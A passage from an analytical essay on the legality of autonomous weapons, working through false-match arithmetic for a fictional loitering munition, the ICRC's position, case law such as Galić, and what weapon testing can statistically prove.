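Even if the boundary holds perfectly, a commander can tell little about the risk without knowing what is inside it. Suppose the square in the fictional mission contains an average of 0.5 civilian vehicles per square kilometre, or 50 in total, and each stays for 20 minutes. If traffic is steady, another 50 replace them every 20 minutes, so 300 more arrive in two hours. Including the 50 present at the start, 350 civilian vehicles pass within the munition's reach.

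In general, the number of vehicles is

N = D × A × (1 + T/S),

where D is the number of civilian vehicles per square kilometre, A the area, T the duration of the search and S the average stay.

Suppose the software wrongly matches one civilian vehicle in 1,000 with the profile for armoured vehicles. The expected number of false matches is 350 × 1/1,000, or 0.35. If the drone carries enough munitions to strike at every match, that is also the expected number of wrongful strikes, and the chance of at least one is 1 − 0.999³⁵⁰, or about 30%. Any such error rate comes from testing, and may not hold in this square.

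An error rate of 0.1% sounds reassuring, but the weapon has 350 opportunities to make the error. The commander can reduce the number of opportunities by shrinking the square, by shortening the search, or by doing both:

| Square | Search time | Average stay | Civilian vehicles | Chance of at least one false match |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 km by 10 km | 2 hours | 20 minutes | 350 | 30% |
| 5 km by 5 km | 2 hours | 10 minutes | about 163 | 15% |
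| 10 km by 10 km | 30 minutes | 20 minutes | 125 | 12% |
| 5 km by 5 km | 30 minutes | 10 minutes | 50 | 5% |

Cutting the area to a quarter reduces the number of vehicles by only a little more than half, because vehicles cross the smaller square in half the time and new ones replace them faster. Cutting the search time to a quarter reduces the number slightly more here, but it does not reduce the number already in the square at the start. Doing both lowers the chance to about 5%.

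By the same arithmetic, a limit on area alone could allow a mission with a much higher risk of a false match than one it forbids. If a motorway carrying 3,000 vehicles an hour crosses a single square kilometre, about 6,000 vehicles pass in two hours, and at the same error rate a false match is almost certain. If 1,000 square kilometres of desert contain ten vehicles at any time, each staying for an hour, the weapon encounters 30 vehicles in two hours, and the chance of a false match is about 3%.

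The target profile matters as much as the traffic. In *Beyond the Ban*, Trabucco and Heller consider a civilian truck carrying building supplies near enemy forces. To spare it, an attacker must recognise that it is a vehicle, that it is a truck and not a tank, that it is civilian, and that it is not carrying ammunition. A profile for tanks needs only the first two steps to spare the truck, a profile for military trucks also needs the third, and a profile for civilian trucks carrying ammunition needs all four. If a broader profile raised the error rate to one in 100, the 350 vehicles would be expected to produce an average of 3.5 false matches, and the chance of at least one would be 97%.

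The profile also determines which contents of the area matter. Israel Aerospace Industries' product page for its Harpy says that users can launch the weapon without prior intelligence on the target's location, in which case the commander relies on the area and the profile alone. The Harpy targets radars, so the 350 cars matter only if they are next to one. The commander would need to count radar transmitters instead, and a single civilian weather radar might be a greater danger than all the traffic.

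IAI's *Mini Harpy* (2025), a brochure for the smaller weapon, advertises automatic search and engagement of "both stationary and moving targets of all types", whether or not they emit radar signals. A user might choose a much narrower target profile for a given mission, but if the weapon were used against its full range of targets, the commander would have to count almost everything in the square.

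The number of strikes a weapon can make affects both the chance of a wrongful strike and how many wrongful strikes are possible. The loitering munition can strike only once, so it can never hit two civilian vehicles. If it finds a tank after an hour, it has by then passed 200 civilian vehicles, and the chance that it hit one of them first is about 18%. The drone with five munitions keeps searching after its first hit, so its chance of a wrongful strike stays near 30% unless it runs out of munitions early. Its chance of making two or more wrongful strikes is about 5%.

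None of these figures includes the harm from a correct strike. If the 50 civilian vehicles were spread evenly over the square, on average only 0.016 of them would be within 100 m of a tank when the munition hit it. But vehicles use roads. If the square has 50 km of road and the tank is on it, the 200 m of road around the tank hold 0.2 civilian vehicles on average, nearly 13 times as many. A correct average density for an area can therefore badly understate the harm to expect where tanks drive.

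### When the assumptions break

The calculation assumes steady traffic. If the fighting drives people out of a nearby town and 300 more cars cross the square, the total rises to 650 and the chance of a false match to 48%. The estimate is likely to go wrong this way because the attack that makes the commander want the mission may also make civilians flee, and old traffic data would not include their cars.

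It also assumes that the software checks each vehicle once and that the checks are independent. A loitering munition circles, so it may check the same car many times. If it made ten independent checks of every vehicle, there would be 3,500 opportunities for error and the chance of a false match would be 97%. If the software always reached the same result for the same vehicle, the chance would stay at 30%. The chance for real software is probably somewhere in between, since a new angle or a change of light can alter the result.

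Dependence between vehicles is harder to handle. Suppose the software classifies every ordinary vehicle correctly but always mistakes one model of combine harvester for an armoured vehicle, and one civilian vehicle in 1,000 is such a harvester. The software's average error rate is still one in 1,000. In winter the risk in this square is close to zero. At harvest time, with ten of these harvesters at work, a wrongful strike is close to certain unless the munition finds a tank first, and a drone with five munitions could hit five harvesters. A commander who multiplied the average rate by the traffic would estimate the same risk for both seasons.

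Some errors make the estimate too high. A small camera may not cover the whole square, and if the munition examines only half the vehicles, the chance falls to about 16%. Trees and low cloud may hide other vehicles. These limits should give a commander little reassurance, because they also make the tanks harder to find, and the commander might respond by searching for longer.

### What a 30% chance means for the commander

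No rule says how high the chance of hitting a civilian vehicle must be for a mission to be unlawful. The ICRC's test for an indiscriminate attack depends on what the commander could reasonably expect. If the chance was 30%, the commander would find it hard to claim that hitting one was unexpected. At 5% the claim is arguable, and states that accept some risk to civilians would probably accept it.

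The duty to take precautions may matter more in practice than any threshold. If scouts can narrow the search to a 5 km square, and half an hour is enough to find the enemy vehicles there, the commander can cut the chance of a wrongful strike to a sixth. The larger mission would then be hard to defend, even if it might have been lawful without an alternative. But the smaller search may miss the enemy, and the law does not require a precaution that makes the attack pointless.

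Soldiers make mistakes too. Trabucco and Heller note that friendly fire destroyed 27 of the 35 American tanks and fighting vehicles lost in the 1991 Gulf War, and they complain that nobody has systematically compared the errors of people and autonomous weapons. Those losses are not direct evidence about civilians, but they show that even trained crews can badly misidentify vehicles. A helicopter crew searching the same square would also have to look at hundreds of vehicles. The right comparison is between the error rates of the crew and the munition over a whole mission.

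The commander can sometimes change what is in the area instead of its size. Boulanin and colleagues list control over the environment, such as keeping civilians out while the weapon operates, among the measures that make an attack easier to judge. If roadblocks kept out nine of every ten civilian vehicles, 35 would pass through the original 10 km square in two hours, and the chance of a false match would fall from 30% to about 3%. That is lower than in the 5 km square with the roads open, and the munition would still have the full two hours to find the tanks. But enemy armour is moving through the square, and a commander who could put roadblocks there might have little need for an autonomous weapon.

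## What a commander must know before activating the weapon

The calculation for the fictional mission assumed 50 civilian vehicles in the square, 20 minutes for each to cross it, and one false match in 1,000. A real commander would have to get such figures from scouts, drones, maps and test reports, some of them hours or months old. The commander would then have to decide whether they justified releasing a munition that might not strike for another two hours.

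### The ICRC's argument in five steps

The ICRC gives a demanding account of what the commander must work out at that moment. Its argument has five steps:

1. Every strike by an autonomous weapon is an act of violence against the adversary, so every strike must comply with the rules on attacks.
2. Only people can determine whether a strike complies. Machines may carry out technical tasks, but people may not hand the legal determination over to them.
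3. After activation, no person chooses the target, the place or the moment of a strike.
4. The commander must therefore assess, before activation, every strike the weapon might make, and must allow for all reasonably foreseeable changes between activation and strike.
5. A person can do this only if strict limits on the targets, the area, the duration and the surroundings keep the number of possible outcomes small.

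Almost everyone accepts that every strike must be lawful, although lawyers disagree about whether to judge strikes separately or together. It is less clear how sure the commander has to be. In one passage the ICRC wants commanders to ensure that "any and all possible strikes" will comply. In another, it says the user need only be "reasonably satisfied" that the attack will not be indiscriminate. Nobody could meet the stricter standard in a square with a public road, because some unlawful strike is always possible there. The ICRC's repeated references to foreseeable changes suggest that it means the less strict one.

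The claim about what happens after activation is true of the choice of target, but with most autonomous weapons other than mines an operator can still stop the strike. The ICRC also wants commanders to keep collecting information during the attack where feasible, and it does not accept instructions issued in advance as a sufficient precaution. Its conclusion that people can make the legal assessments only before activation therefore goes too far. The conclusion does hold in practice for the fictional munition, because the enemy may jam its radio link, so the commander's advance assessment has to be good enough without later updates.

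The need for strict limits depends on how many kinds of outcome are possible. In the fictional square there might be four: a tank in an empty field, a tank on a road among cars, a tank beside the village, and a harvester that the software mistakes for a tank. The commander can judge whether each kind would be lawful and how likely it is, without imagining every strike separately. A limit helps if it removes one of the kinds or makes it rarer. Excluding a village from a small area removes a kind of outcome, but halving a much larger uniform desert does not.

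The most disputed of the five premises is that only people may make the legal determination, and it matters most for the duty to verify targets. The objection that the whole argument asks for too much comes first.

### A reasonable judgement on the information available

The legal standard is what a commander could reasonably expect, and it long predates concerns about autonomous drones. The ICRC seems to want commanders to know more than anyone in war does.

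A standard test for a disproportionate attack comes from *Prosecutor v. Stanislav Galic* (2003), a trial judgment of the International Criminal Tribunal for the former Yugoslavia (ICTY), the United Nations court for crimes committed in the Yugoslav wars. The court convicted Galić, who had commanded the Bosnian Serb corps around Sarajevo for almost two years, over a campaign of sniping and shelling against the city's civilians. Under the test, an attack is disproportionate if a "reasonably well-informed person" in the attacker's circumstances, making sensible use of what was known, could have expected excessive civilian casualties.

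The test applies to commanders in their own circumstances, so a captain at a field headquarters does not have to match an analyst who has a week to study satellite images. It also considers only the information available at the time. According to the tribunal's digest of the case, ICTY's *The Prosecutor v. Stanislav Galic* (2003), the judges based this on the words "expected" and "anticipated" in the proportionality rule and on a German declaration against judging such decisions by hindsight. An attacker whose shells hit soldiers can still fail the test. In one shelling incident half the victims were soldiers, but the judges found that whoever planned the attack could clearly expect excessive harm to civilians.

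Suppose the fictional munition destroys a harvester. If the test report listed harvesters among the false matches and it was harvest time, a reasonably well-informed person would have expected this. If the software had never mistaken a farm machine for a tank in extensive testing, the strike might be a lawful mistake.

A criminal conviction needs more than a bad judgement. In Galić, the prosecution had to prove that the attacker acted wilfully, which includes recklessness but not negligence. A commander who knows about the harvesters and launches anyway has accepted that the munition may hit one. One who failed to read the test report out of carelessness might escape conviction, but would still have broken the duty to do everything feasible to verify the target.

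That duty is also why a commander gains nothing under the reasonable commander standard by staying ignorant. Sari's *Target Selection by Autonomous Weapon Systems* (2026), a study of the verification duty, collects the guidance that states give their forces. New Zealand's manual tells commanders to consider what reconnaissance they have available, how complete and reliable their information already is, and the risk to the troops who would gather more. An army with an idle surveillance drone therefore has to do more to verify its targets than an army without one.

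There is also a minimum that the commander must know. Sari cites a 1973 commentary on the draft Protocol, under which an attacker who knows nothing about whether a military objective exists, or where it is, may not attack. When the Yugoslavia tribunal tried the shelling of Dubrovnik's Old Town, it gave no weight to a bare assertion that enemy forces might have been inside the walls. The fictional commander has reason to believe that armoured vehicles are in the square. A commander who sent the munition there just to see what it would find would be in a much weaker position.

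### Artillery and missiles as a comparison

*Bombs, Bots, and the Principle of Distinction*, an article in the Texas National Security Review, takes the objection further. Soldiers clearing a trench can see whether an enemy is too badly wounded to fight, and they must hold fire if he is. Pilots and artillery crews usually cannot see this, and the law does not require them to. The article traces this to the "Rendulic rule", named after a German general tried after the Second World War, under which courts judge a decision by the information reasonably available to the person who made it. On this view, a weapon is not illegal just because it makes an enemy's status hard to determine.

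The information behind a long-range missile strike is also old by the time the missile hits. A cruise missile flying at 800 km/h takes an hour to reach a target 800 km away, and people can walk into the target area during that hour.

But the missile's planners have to know about only one place. If its fragments were dangerous within 100 m, as the fictional munition's are, that place would be a circle of about 0.03 square kilometres, which they might be able to study for weeks. The fictional square contains more than 3,000 circles of that size, and the strike may fall in nearly any of them during two hours. The ICRC itself presents the difference as partly one of degree, which is a good reason to limit autonomous weapons but a poor reason to ban them. The article concedes much of this and accepts that an autonomous weapon without limits of time and place could pose grave risks to large areas.

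The article's author and the ICRC still disagree about the risk that remains within the limits. The article's example is an anti-tank weapon that may hit some of the civilian construction vehicles in its area. Its author thinks the use may still be lawful if destroying the enemy's armour is critical, no available weapon is more discriminate, and the military advantage outweighs the risk to civilians. The ICRC would call the attack indiscriminate if the commander could reasonably expect the construction vehicles to trigger strikes.

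The ICRC has the stronger argument when such strikes are likely. The proportionality rule covers incidental harm from an attack on a lawful target, and harm to an excavator that the weapon itself selects is hardly incidental. The ICRC's argument is weaker when such strikes are very unlikely, because every weapon sometimes hits the wrong thing and the law has never required commanders to stop using weapons for that reason.

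### Verifying a target that nobody has found

The duty to verify in Article 57 applies to "the objectives to be attacked", but the fictional commander has no particular objective to verify when activating the weapon.

Sari divides the duty into four tasks. Someone must gather information about the possible target, assess how reliable it is, decide whether the law classes the target as a military objective, and confirm that the information and classification apply to the object about to be hit. Sari calls the last task individuation. Nobody can do it for a whole category of targets, because knowing that mobile rocket launchers are military objectives by nature does not show whether the object the sensor has detected is a launcher or a lorry.

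Sari bases this reading on the article's wording, its drafting history and the case law. In Dragomir Milošević, the Yugoslavia tribunal's appeals judges refused to accept that the character of a zone made attacks there lawful, and insisted on looking at the people targeted in each incident. A commander therefore cannot verify a target by drawing an operating area on a map and declaring everything inside it hostile.

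When a weapon searches for its own targets, the division of the four tasks between people and software depends on the weapon. With Israel's Harpy, people decide before launch that hostile air-defence radars are lawful targets, and they load a library of those radars' signals. The Harpy then detects a signal, compares it with the library and dives if they match. Matching leaves little room for judgement because the signal defines the category. The weapon breaks off its attack if the radar switches off before impact.

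As a contrasting case, Sari imagines a variant of the SPICE-250, an Israeli guided munition with image recognition. Operators normally assign each SPICE-250 its target. The imagined version would search an area for both air-defence systems and self-propelled guns, rank what it finds and track its chosen target until impact. It would rely on learned visual features as a proxy for the legal category, so the commander would need to know how well those features match the category. The weapon would also have to keep tracking the right object until impact.

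The law does not settle how certain an attacker must be that a target is lawful. The conference that adopted the Protocol rejected as unrealistic a duty to "ensure" that objectives are military, and instead required attackers to do "everything feasible" to verify it. The ICRC's commentary on the Protocol says that even slight doubt requires more information. According to Sari, the British manual gives a target the benefit of the doubt only where the doubt is substantial, while Norway's requires that a target be more likely lawful than not. He writes that France and Spain ask for reasonable certainty, and the United States for an honest belief that goes beyond speculation. Sari thinks no fixed threshold can be right, because the required certainty should depend on the military advantage and the danger of a mistake.

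Whichever threshold applies, the commander needs some idea of how many enemy vehicles are in the square to tell whether the munition will meet it. Suppose that the software recognises 90% of the tanks it examines and that, as before, the civilian traffic produces 0.35 false matches on average. If five tanks are there, the software makes 4.5 correct matches on average, so about 93% of the expected matches are tanks. If there is only a rumour of a single tank, and the commander thinks it has an even chance of being true, the expected number of correct matches falls to 0.45, and only 56% of the expected matches are tanks. That barely passes Norway's test and would be hard to call reasonable certainty, although the weapon, the square and the traffic have not changed.

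Sari uses the four tasks to argue against the ICRC. If someone must confirm the particular target, the commander cannot complete the verification at activation, because nobody has found the target yet. The ICRC must either accept that no weapon that selects its own targets can ever be lawful, which it does not believe, or let software do part of the verifying. Sari sees no obstacle to using software this way, because Article 57 does not specify what instruments people use to carry out their duty. Software that holds fire whenever its confidence drops below a set level applies the presumption of civilian status, though people must still judge whether that level is reasonable. Sari thinks that, other things being equal, the law requires a person to verify the target if they could feasibly do so more reliably than the software.

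Sari's argument is persuasive about the text, but it leaves most of the commander's work in place. Someone still has to choose the profile, the confidence level and the area before activation, and needs evidence that those choices suit this square. On Sari's view, the commander could know less about who was in the square if better software let the munition reliably check each target and its surroundings just before impact. The ICRC would still require the commander to judge the possible strikes beforehand.

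### Can a small area make up for the missing judgement?

Other critics think the ICRC asks for too little. Before states met in Geneva in November 2026, Human Rights Watch (2026), Amnesty International and Stop Killer Robots jointly objected that autonomous weapons select targets "based on sensor processing rather than human input". They called for prohibiting some of these weapons and controlling others. But their objection applies as much to a weapon searching one field as to one searching a province, because limiting the area doesn't put a person's judgement into the selection of targets.

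Sari cites a 2016 chapter in which Eliav Lieblich and Eyal Benvenisti argue that using autonomous weapons is unlawful because the law requires an attacker to exercise discretion and automated systems cannot do so.

One reply is that states do not accept this. The Geneva expert group's June 2026 draft prohibits some autonomous weapons and requires armed forces to use the rest lawfully. As Sari points out, that requirement would make no sense if all autonomous weapons were unlawful. The draft shows what states believe, though they could be wrong.

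A judgement at the moment of the strike matters only when it could differ from the one the commander made before activating the weapon. If every object in the area that might match the target profile is a lawful target with no civilians near it, a person watching the last few seconds would approve every strike. Tight limits on the weapon's use bring the commander closer to that situation.

Limiting the weapon's operating area never quite gives a commander certainty about what it will strike. A tank crew may climb out with their hands up, or the commander's own side may capture the tank and drive it home. The tank would still match the weapon's target profile, though a person watching might notice the change and stop the strike. How much this matters depends on how often such surprises occur and whether a supervised weapon was available. Some opponents of autonomous weapons also believe that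 a person should decide every killing, however predictable the circumstances, and limiting the area does not answer that objection. The ICRC treats such ethical concerns as separate from the rules on attack.

### Weighing harm when the place is open

Sari concludes that the proportionality rule does not apply until the weapon has chosen its target, because the expected civilian harm and the anticipated military advantage both depend on where the weapon strikes.

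The wording of Article 57 counts against Sari's reading. It requires commanders to refrain from "deciding to launch" an attack that may be expected to cause excessive harm, and they make that decision before the weapon has found a target. Sari's reading would also leave nobody to apply the rule if the enemy jammed the link to the weapon, unless the commander had made arrangements beforehand. Sari accepts that the commander must make such arrangements and describes three ways to do so.

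An operator can make the proportionality assessment when the weapon reports a target, but this takes time and requires a working link. The software could make it instead, but almost everyone agrees that current systems cannot make such a judgement. Alternatively, the weapon can break off the attack whenever it detects civilians or civilian objects near the target, so that no weighing is necessary.

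For the fictional munition, breaking off is the most practical of these. Along the square's roads, there are on average 0.2 civilian vehicles within 100 m of a tank. If the vehicles are scattered at random, a munition that held fire whenever at least one was that close would pass up only about 18% of its chances to attack on the roads. But it can break off only if its sensors detect the civilians, and they do not detect a family inside a farmhouse.

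The commander therefore still has to consider each kind of place in the square before activation. A strike in an open field may harm nobody. A strike on the road may be acceptable if the munition breaks off when cars are near. The commander can draw exclusion zones around the village and the farmhouses. The ICRC would also count indirect harm that a commander can reasonably foresee, such as a hospital losing power because a tank was next to a substation. The substation therefore needs an exclusion zone too, even if nobody lives within a kilometre of it.

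The military advantage of destroying a target can also change. Destroying a tank may bring a large advantage at noon, while the enemy is preparing an attack, and a much smaller one at two o'clock, when the attack has failed and the tanks are withdrawing. A commander who expects the battle to turn within an hour has a reason to end the weapon's search before that happens.

### How fast the information ages

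Suppose a reconnaissance drone last flew over the square at 11:15 and found no civilian vehicles, and the commander activates the munition at noon. A car travelling at 60 km/h covers a kilometre a minute, so a car that was 45 km away during the flight could be in the square at activation. A car that was 165 km away could be there by the time the search ends at 14:00.

| What the scouts saw | Speed | Possible distance after 45 minutes | Possible distance after 2 hours 45 minutes |
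|---|---|---|---|
| House | 0 km/h | 0 km | 0 km |
| Person on foot | 5 km/h | about 4 km | about 14 km |
| Merchant ship | 28 km/h | 21 km | 77 km |
| Car | 60 km/h | 45 km | 165 km |

The commander could have been certain that the square would stay empty until 14:00 only if the drone had found no cars within 165 km of it, an area of about 92,000 square kilometres, roughly the size of Portugal. No commander can have that certainty, and the Galić test does not require it, since few of the cars in that area would be heading for the square.

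Old information can still be useful if the commander treats it as an estimate of traffic. In the busier version of the square, with 50 vehicles that each stay for 20 minutes, every vehicle in an 11:15 photograph would have left by noon. The photograph would be useless for locating vehicles at noon, but its count would still be good because about 50 others would have taken their place. The count stays good until something changes the traffic, such as the end of a school day or an attack on the next town.

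Observers on the approach roads can warn of such a change. If they watch every road out to 15 km beyond the edge of the square, they can give 15 minutes' notice of a car travelling at 60 km/h. The notice is useful only if somebody can still stop the munition. Otherwise the commander has to shorten the search.

Military manuals treat target information as something that can go out of date, even when a person picks the target. Sari cites the British manual's example of an enemy headquarters, which stops being a military objective once the formation using it moves elsewhere. Sari also cites the Danish and Norwegian manuals, under which the duty to verify a target continues after it is placed on an approved list.

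The type of target matters so much for an autonomous weapon because the legal status of some targets, such as the headquarters or a requisitioned truck, depends on their use. An assessment of that status can go out of date, as a traffic count can. A tank that scouts see at 11:15 will still be a military objective by nature at 13:00. When the target profile covers only such objectives, the commander doesn't have to forecast changes in their use, and can concentrate on whether the weapon will recognise tanks and who will be near them.

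Objects that are military objectives by purpose are even harder to identify, because their status depends on how the enemy intends to use them, which a sensor cannot measure. The ICRC therefore rejects classifying objects as military objectives in advance, except to some extent when they are military by nature.

Even then, an object's status as a military objective is more stable but not permanent. An abandoned, rusting tank still matches the target profile, but destroying it may bring no definite military advantage. Attacking it would waste a munition and could kill people stripping it for scrap, so the commander needs to know where such wrecks are.

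### Open sea, with a warship profile

Suppose a commander sends a weapon to search a square of open sea, 100 km on each side, for one class of enemy warship. The area is 100 times larger than the fictional square, but the commander can probably know it better, because ships are few, large and slow, and a patrol aircraft may be able to find most of them in a morning. If ten merchant ships pass through and the software wrongly matches one in 1,000 such ships, the chance of at least one false match is about 1%. The real error rate could well be lower because, as *Bombs, Bots, and the Principle of Distinction* argues, warships have no civilian counterparts that anyone could reasonably mistake for them.

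The serious danger is that a ship the weapon must not attack matches its target profile perfectly. Shipyards sell the same class of frigate to several navies, and one of them may be neutral. At 30 knots a neutral frigate covers about 110 km in two hours, so the commander has to know of every neutral warship within that distance of the square at activation. The commander also has to know whether a hospital ship is nearby, since hospital ships have special legal protection. A navy can often find out about both. The commander also has to consider that a warship may surrender by lowering its flag, which a weapon listening for engine noise would miss. That possibility is a reason to keep an operator in contact with the weapon.

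### An evacuated front line

Suppose that three weeks ago the authorities ordered everyone out of a strip along the front. The commander may be tempted to treat every vehicle still moving there as military and to use a target profile that covers all vehicles.

An evacuation order is evidence that people were told to leave, but some will have stayed because they are old or ill, and others will come back to feed animals or fetch belongings. The ICTY held in Galić that an attacker's duties remain even when the defender fails to move civilians away from military objectives. In Milošević, the appeals judges refused to rely on the character of a zone, which supports the same conclusion.

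Suppose five civilian vehicles enter the strip during the search. A weapon with the armoured-vehicle profile and an error rate of one in 1,000 per vehicle has a 0.5% chance of wrongly matching at least one of them. A drone with five munitions and a profile for all vehicles could destroy all five without any technical error. The evacuation makes the armoured-vehicle profile much safer but does little to justify the all-vehicle profile.

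The commander should look for recent signs of life, such as smoke from chimneys, washing on lines or tyre tracks at farm gates, and ask aid organisations about their convoys, because an evacuation order alone gives little information about who is still there. With the information from these checks, a search for armoured vehicles along an evacuated front is perhaps the strongest case on land for a mobile autonomous weapon.

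### An inhabited town

In a town, an attack on a tank may be unlawful because of who is nearby, even if the munition recognises the tank as reliably as it would anywhere else. At a density of 3,000 residents per square kilometre, an average of about 94 people live within any circle of 100 m radius. Some have fled and others are at work, but most of those who remain are indoors, where the munition cannot detect them. A munition that breaks off its attack only when it detects people may therefore strike beside a full apartment block, while one that treats every house as occupied will almost never strike.

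A commander cannot rely on an average of expected civilian harm across the area. Hitting a tank under a block of flats would be expected to cause far more harm than hitting one in a walled depot a street away. A count of residents also goes out of date quickly, since one rumour of an attack can fill the cellars or empty the district. The ICRC regards cities as particularly hard for this reason, and also because damage to power or water supplies has such wide effects there. In a town, the area a commander could judge would usually be a single building or yard, with someone watching it until the strike.

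In a hypothetical case in *Bombs, Bots, and the Principle of Distinction*, an enemy command centre stands next to an office building, and between five and ten civilians, such as cleaners and secretaries, work among the officers inside. The attacker can drop a guided bomb, which would kill everyone in the command centre, or send in an autonomous armed drone that recognises uniforms and weapons. The drone sometimes mistakes mops for rifles and telephone receivers for pistols, so the attacker expects it to kill three to five civilians. The example assumes that up to 20 civilian deaths would be proportionate, so either attack would meet that limit, but *Bombs, Bots, and the Principle of Distinction* concludes that the attacker may not use the bomb when the drone is available.

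The ICRC would object that each person the drone selects is the target of a separate attack, so the attacker would be sending it in expecting it to attack cleaners. The author answers that the attacker is directing the drone at the command centre and that the civilian deaths are incidental, as they would be with the bomb. They disagree about the meaning of "attack". If the author is right, the example seriously challenges the ICRC's proposal to keep autonomous weapons away from civilians altogether, because more civilians would die if the attacker used the bomb instead.

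The argument that a commander can know enough to judge an attack lawful is much weaker for large areas. When the drone is confined to one building, the attacker knows the building, roughly how many civilians work there, and which objects confuse the drone. If the same drone searched the whole town for soldiers to attack for two hours, the attacker could no longer say whether it would kill four civilians or forty.

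## Predicting how the weapon will behave in a given area

Even if scouts counted every car in the fictional square, the commander might still not know how the munition would react to them. In the command-centre example, the attacker could know that the drone confused mops with rifles only because someone had already discovered it. For a weapon sent to a new place, such knowledge comes from tests elsewhere, from what engineers know about the design, and from earlier missions. The commander has to judge how much of it applies to this square.

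### Reliability, predictability and understandability

Reliability is how often a weapon works as its makers intend under given conditions. Predictability is whether a person can foresee what the weapon will do in a particular place and period, including how often it will fail there. Understandability is whether a person can grasp why the weapon reacts as it does.

A weapon can have one of these properties without the others. A munition whose fuse fails one time in twenty wherever soldiers use it is not very reliable, but a commander can plan for the failures. The software that mistakes one model of combine harvester for a tank has a good average error rate, but people who do not know about that mistake cannot predict what the software will do at harvest time. An image-recognition network may have a well-measured error rate in a particular valley even though its engineers cannot explain why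 it matched a certain lorry.

The ICRC treats reliability, accuracy and predictability as critical to whether a weapon is indiscriminate by nature, and therefore unlawful everywhere. If a weapon's design leaves the user unable to "understand, predict or explain" its output, the ICRC considers using it "tantamount to blind firing". In its summary, the ICRC calls for a ban on weapons whose functioning and effects cannot be sufficiently "understood, predicted or explained", which could be read as covering only weapons that fail on all three counts. But in its detailed recommendation it writes "understood, predicted and explained", so failing on one count would be enough. Under that wording, the network in the valley would be unlawful however well testers had measured its errors.

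The stricter requirement, that the user understand how the weapon works, is hard to derive from existing law, which requires the user to be able to direct the weapon at a military objective and limit its effects. Accurate prediction seems to be enough for that. Armies rely on dogs to find mines without being able to explain how the dogs do it. Understanding the weapon still helps people judge whether a test result from one place will hold in another.

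In their 2020 study, Boulanin and colleagues say the user should have "reasonable certainty" about the weapon's effects in an attack. To have it, the commander must deal with uncertainty about both what will turn up in the area and how the software will respond, and better scouting reduces only the first.

### Where surprises come from

Ground and weather change what the sensors measure. A heat sensor picks out a tank because the tank is warmer or cooler than the soil behind it. Around dawn and dusk the two can be the same temperature, and the tank then almost disappears from the image. Snow, mud, foliage and the metal cages that some crews weld onto tanks to protect against drones all alter outlines. Changes that hide tanks mainly disadvantage the attacker, but others can make a car look more like a tank, for example when drifting snow covers its wheels and windows.

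Recognition software can also mislabel unfamiliar objects. Much of it assigns whatever it detects to one of the categories it learned from examples. If no example showed a tracked snow groomer, the software may label one a tank with a high confidence score. The score reflects how well the object fits one known category compared with the others, not how familiar the object is. Sari suggests software that holds fire when its confidence drops below a set level, but this safeguard does not help when the software gives a wrong label a high score.

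An enemy can also create surprises deliberately. Suppose the fictional square contains five tanks and 15 inflatable decoys that the software cannot tell from tanks. A munition that meets them in random order hits a real tank one time in four. The commander's expected advantage falls to a quarter, while the danger to anyone driving past the impact stays the same. A mission that was proportionate without the decoys may therefore not be proportionate with them, if the commander has reason to suspect they are there. The enemy also chooses where to put the decoys, which gives it some influence over where the munition strikes. An error rate measured on ordinary traffic is a poor guide to how the software will perform against an opponent looking for its weak points.

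Some software keeps learning after activation. Suppose the drone with five munitions treats everything it has struck as a confirmed tank and adjusts its target profile to match. If its first strike hits a harvester, it becomes more likely to strike the next one. The ICRC worries that such weapons can change how they function after an attack has begun, and so apply force in circumstances the user did not foresee. Learning also invalidates the tests, because the drone has since altered the software that was tested. Both problems are easy to avoid by keeping the software unchanged from the tests until the strike, since the drone in the fictional mission doesn't need to learn anything within two hours.

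Swarms are harder to deal with, because the interaction is often the reason for using one. Suppose ten munitions share what they detect, and each tends to fly towards a tank that another has reported. One mistaken report of a harvester could then draw several munitions to the same farm, which no test of a single munition would reveal. Sharing can also prevent errors, for instance if two munitions have to agree before either strikes. If each mistakes one vehicle in 1,000 for a target and their errors are independent, both will be wrong about only one vehicle in a million. But if both run the same software and one mistakes a harvester for a tank, the other will probably make the same mistake when it looks at that harvester.

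The ICRC notes that complex swarms may show emergent behaviour (unprogrammed patterns that arise from interaction), so a commander could predict their performance only as a probability distribution. It doubts that a commander could reasonably anticipate their effects, and concludes that such weapons, when based on machine learning, would likely be indiscriminate by nature. But having to predict by probability does not in itself make a weapon unlawful. Artillery officers also predict by probability where their shells will land, and the law asks what a commander could reasonably expect. A stronger objection is that nobody may have a reliable distribution for a swarm. If each of the ten munitions can be searching, diving or following another's report, there are 59,049 possible combinations of states, not counting differences in what is on the ground.

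### What a clean test can prove

Suppose testers show the software n civilian vehicles and it makes no false match. How low an error rate have they shown? If the true rate is p and the trials are independent, the chance of such a clean run is (1 − p)ⁿ. By convention, testers report as their upper bound the rate at which a clean run would happen only 5% of the time:

(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05, so p ≈ 3/n.

The 3 comes from the natural logarithm of 0.05, which is almost exactly −3. After 300 clean trials the testers can therefore claim only that the error rate is below 1%, and they need about 3,000 to claim that it is below one in 1,000. In the fictional square, where 350 civilian vehicles pass within the munition's reach in two hours, the same results look like this:

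| Clean trials | Upper bound on the error rate | Upper bound on the chance of at least one false match in the square |
|---|---|---|
| 300 | 1% | 97% |
| 1,000 | 0.3% | 65% |
| 3,000 | 0.1% | 30% |
| 20,000 | 0.015% | 5% |

A weapon that makes no errors in a test of 300 vehicles could still be almost certain to mistake at least one civilian vehicle in this square for a target.

A long run of trials without an error is also hard to achieve. A weapon with a true error rate of one in 1,000 vehicles has only a 5% chance of getting through 3,000 without a mistake. To have a 90% chance, it would need a true error rate of about one in 28,000. Testers who see one error can still claim a rate below one in 1,000, but they need about 4,700 trials, and with two errors they need about 6,300. They also may not repeat the test until the weapon passes, because a weapon with an error rate of one in 1,000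 would have an even chance of passing at least once in 14 attempts at 3,000 trials, even if engineers made only a small, useless change after each failure.

The trials also have to be independent. If 3,000 images show 150 vehicles from 20 angles each, and the software tends to treat all images of a vehicle alike, the testers have something closer to 150 trials than 3,000, and the bound is about 2%.

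The most serious limit is that the bound holds only for conditions like those in the test. Suppose 90% of the trials took place in clear weather, where the software wrongly matches 0.05% of civilian vehicles, and 10% in rain, where it wrongly matches 0.55%. The average is 0.1%, the figure assumed for the fictional mission. But the chance of at least one false match among the 350 vehicles is about 16% on a clear day and about 85% in rain. As with the harvesters, the average doesn't show this difference. If the testers ran 3,000 trials in that proportion, only 300 were in rain, so even with no errors they could claim only that the false-match rate in rain is below 1%.

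Testing each set of conditions separately soon requires a very large number of trials. Four kinds of weather, three kinds of ground and two seasons make 24 combinations, which would take 72,000 failure-free trials at 3,000 per combination. Simulation makes it easier to run that many trials, but only for the conditions its programmers thought of.

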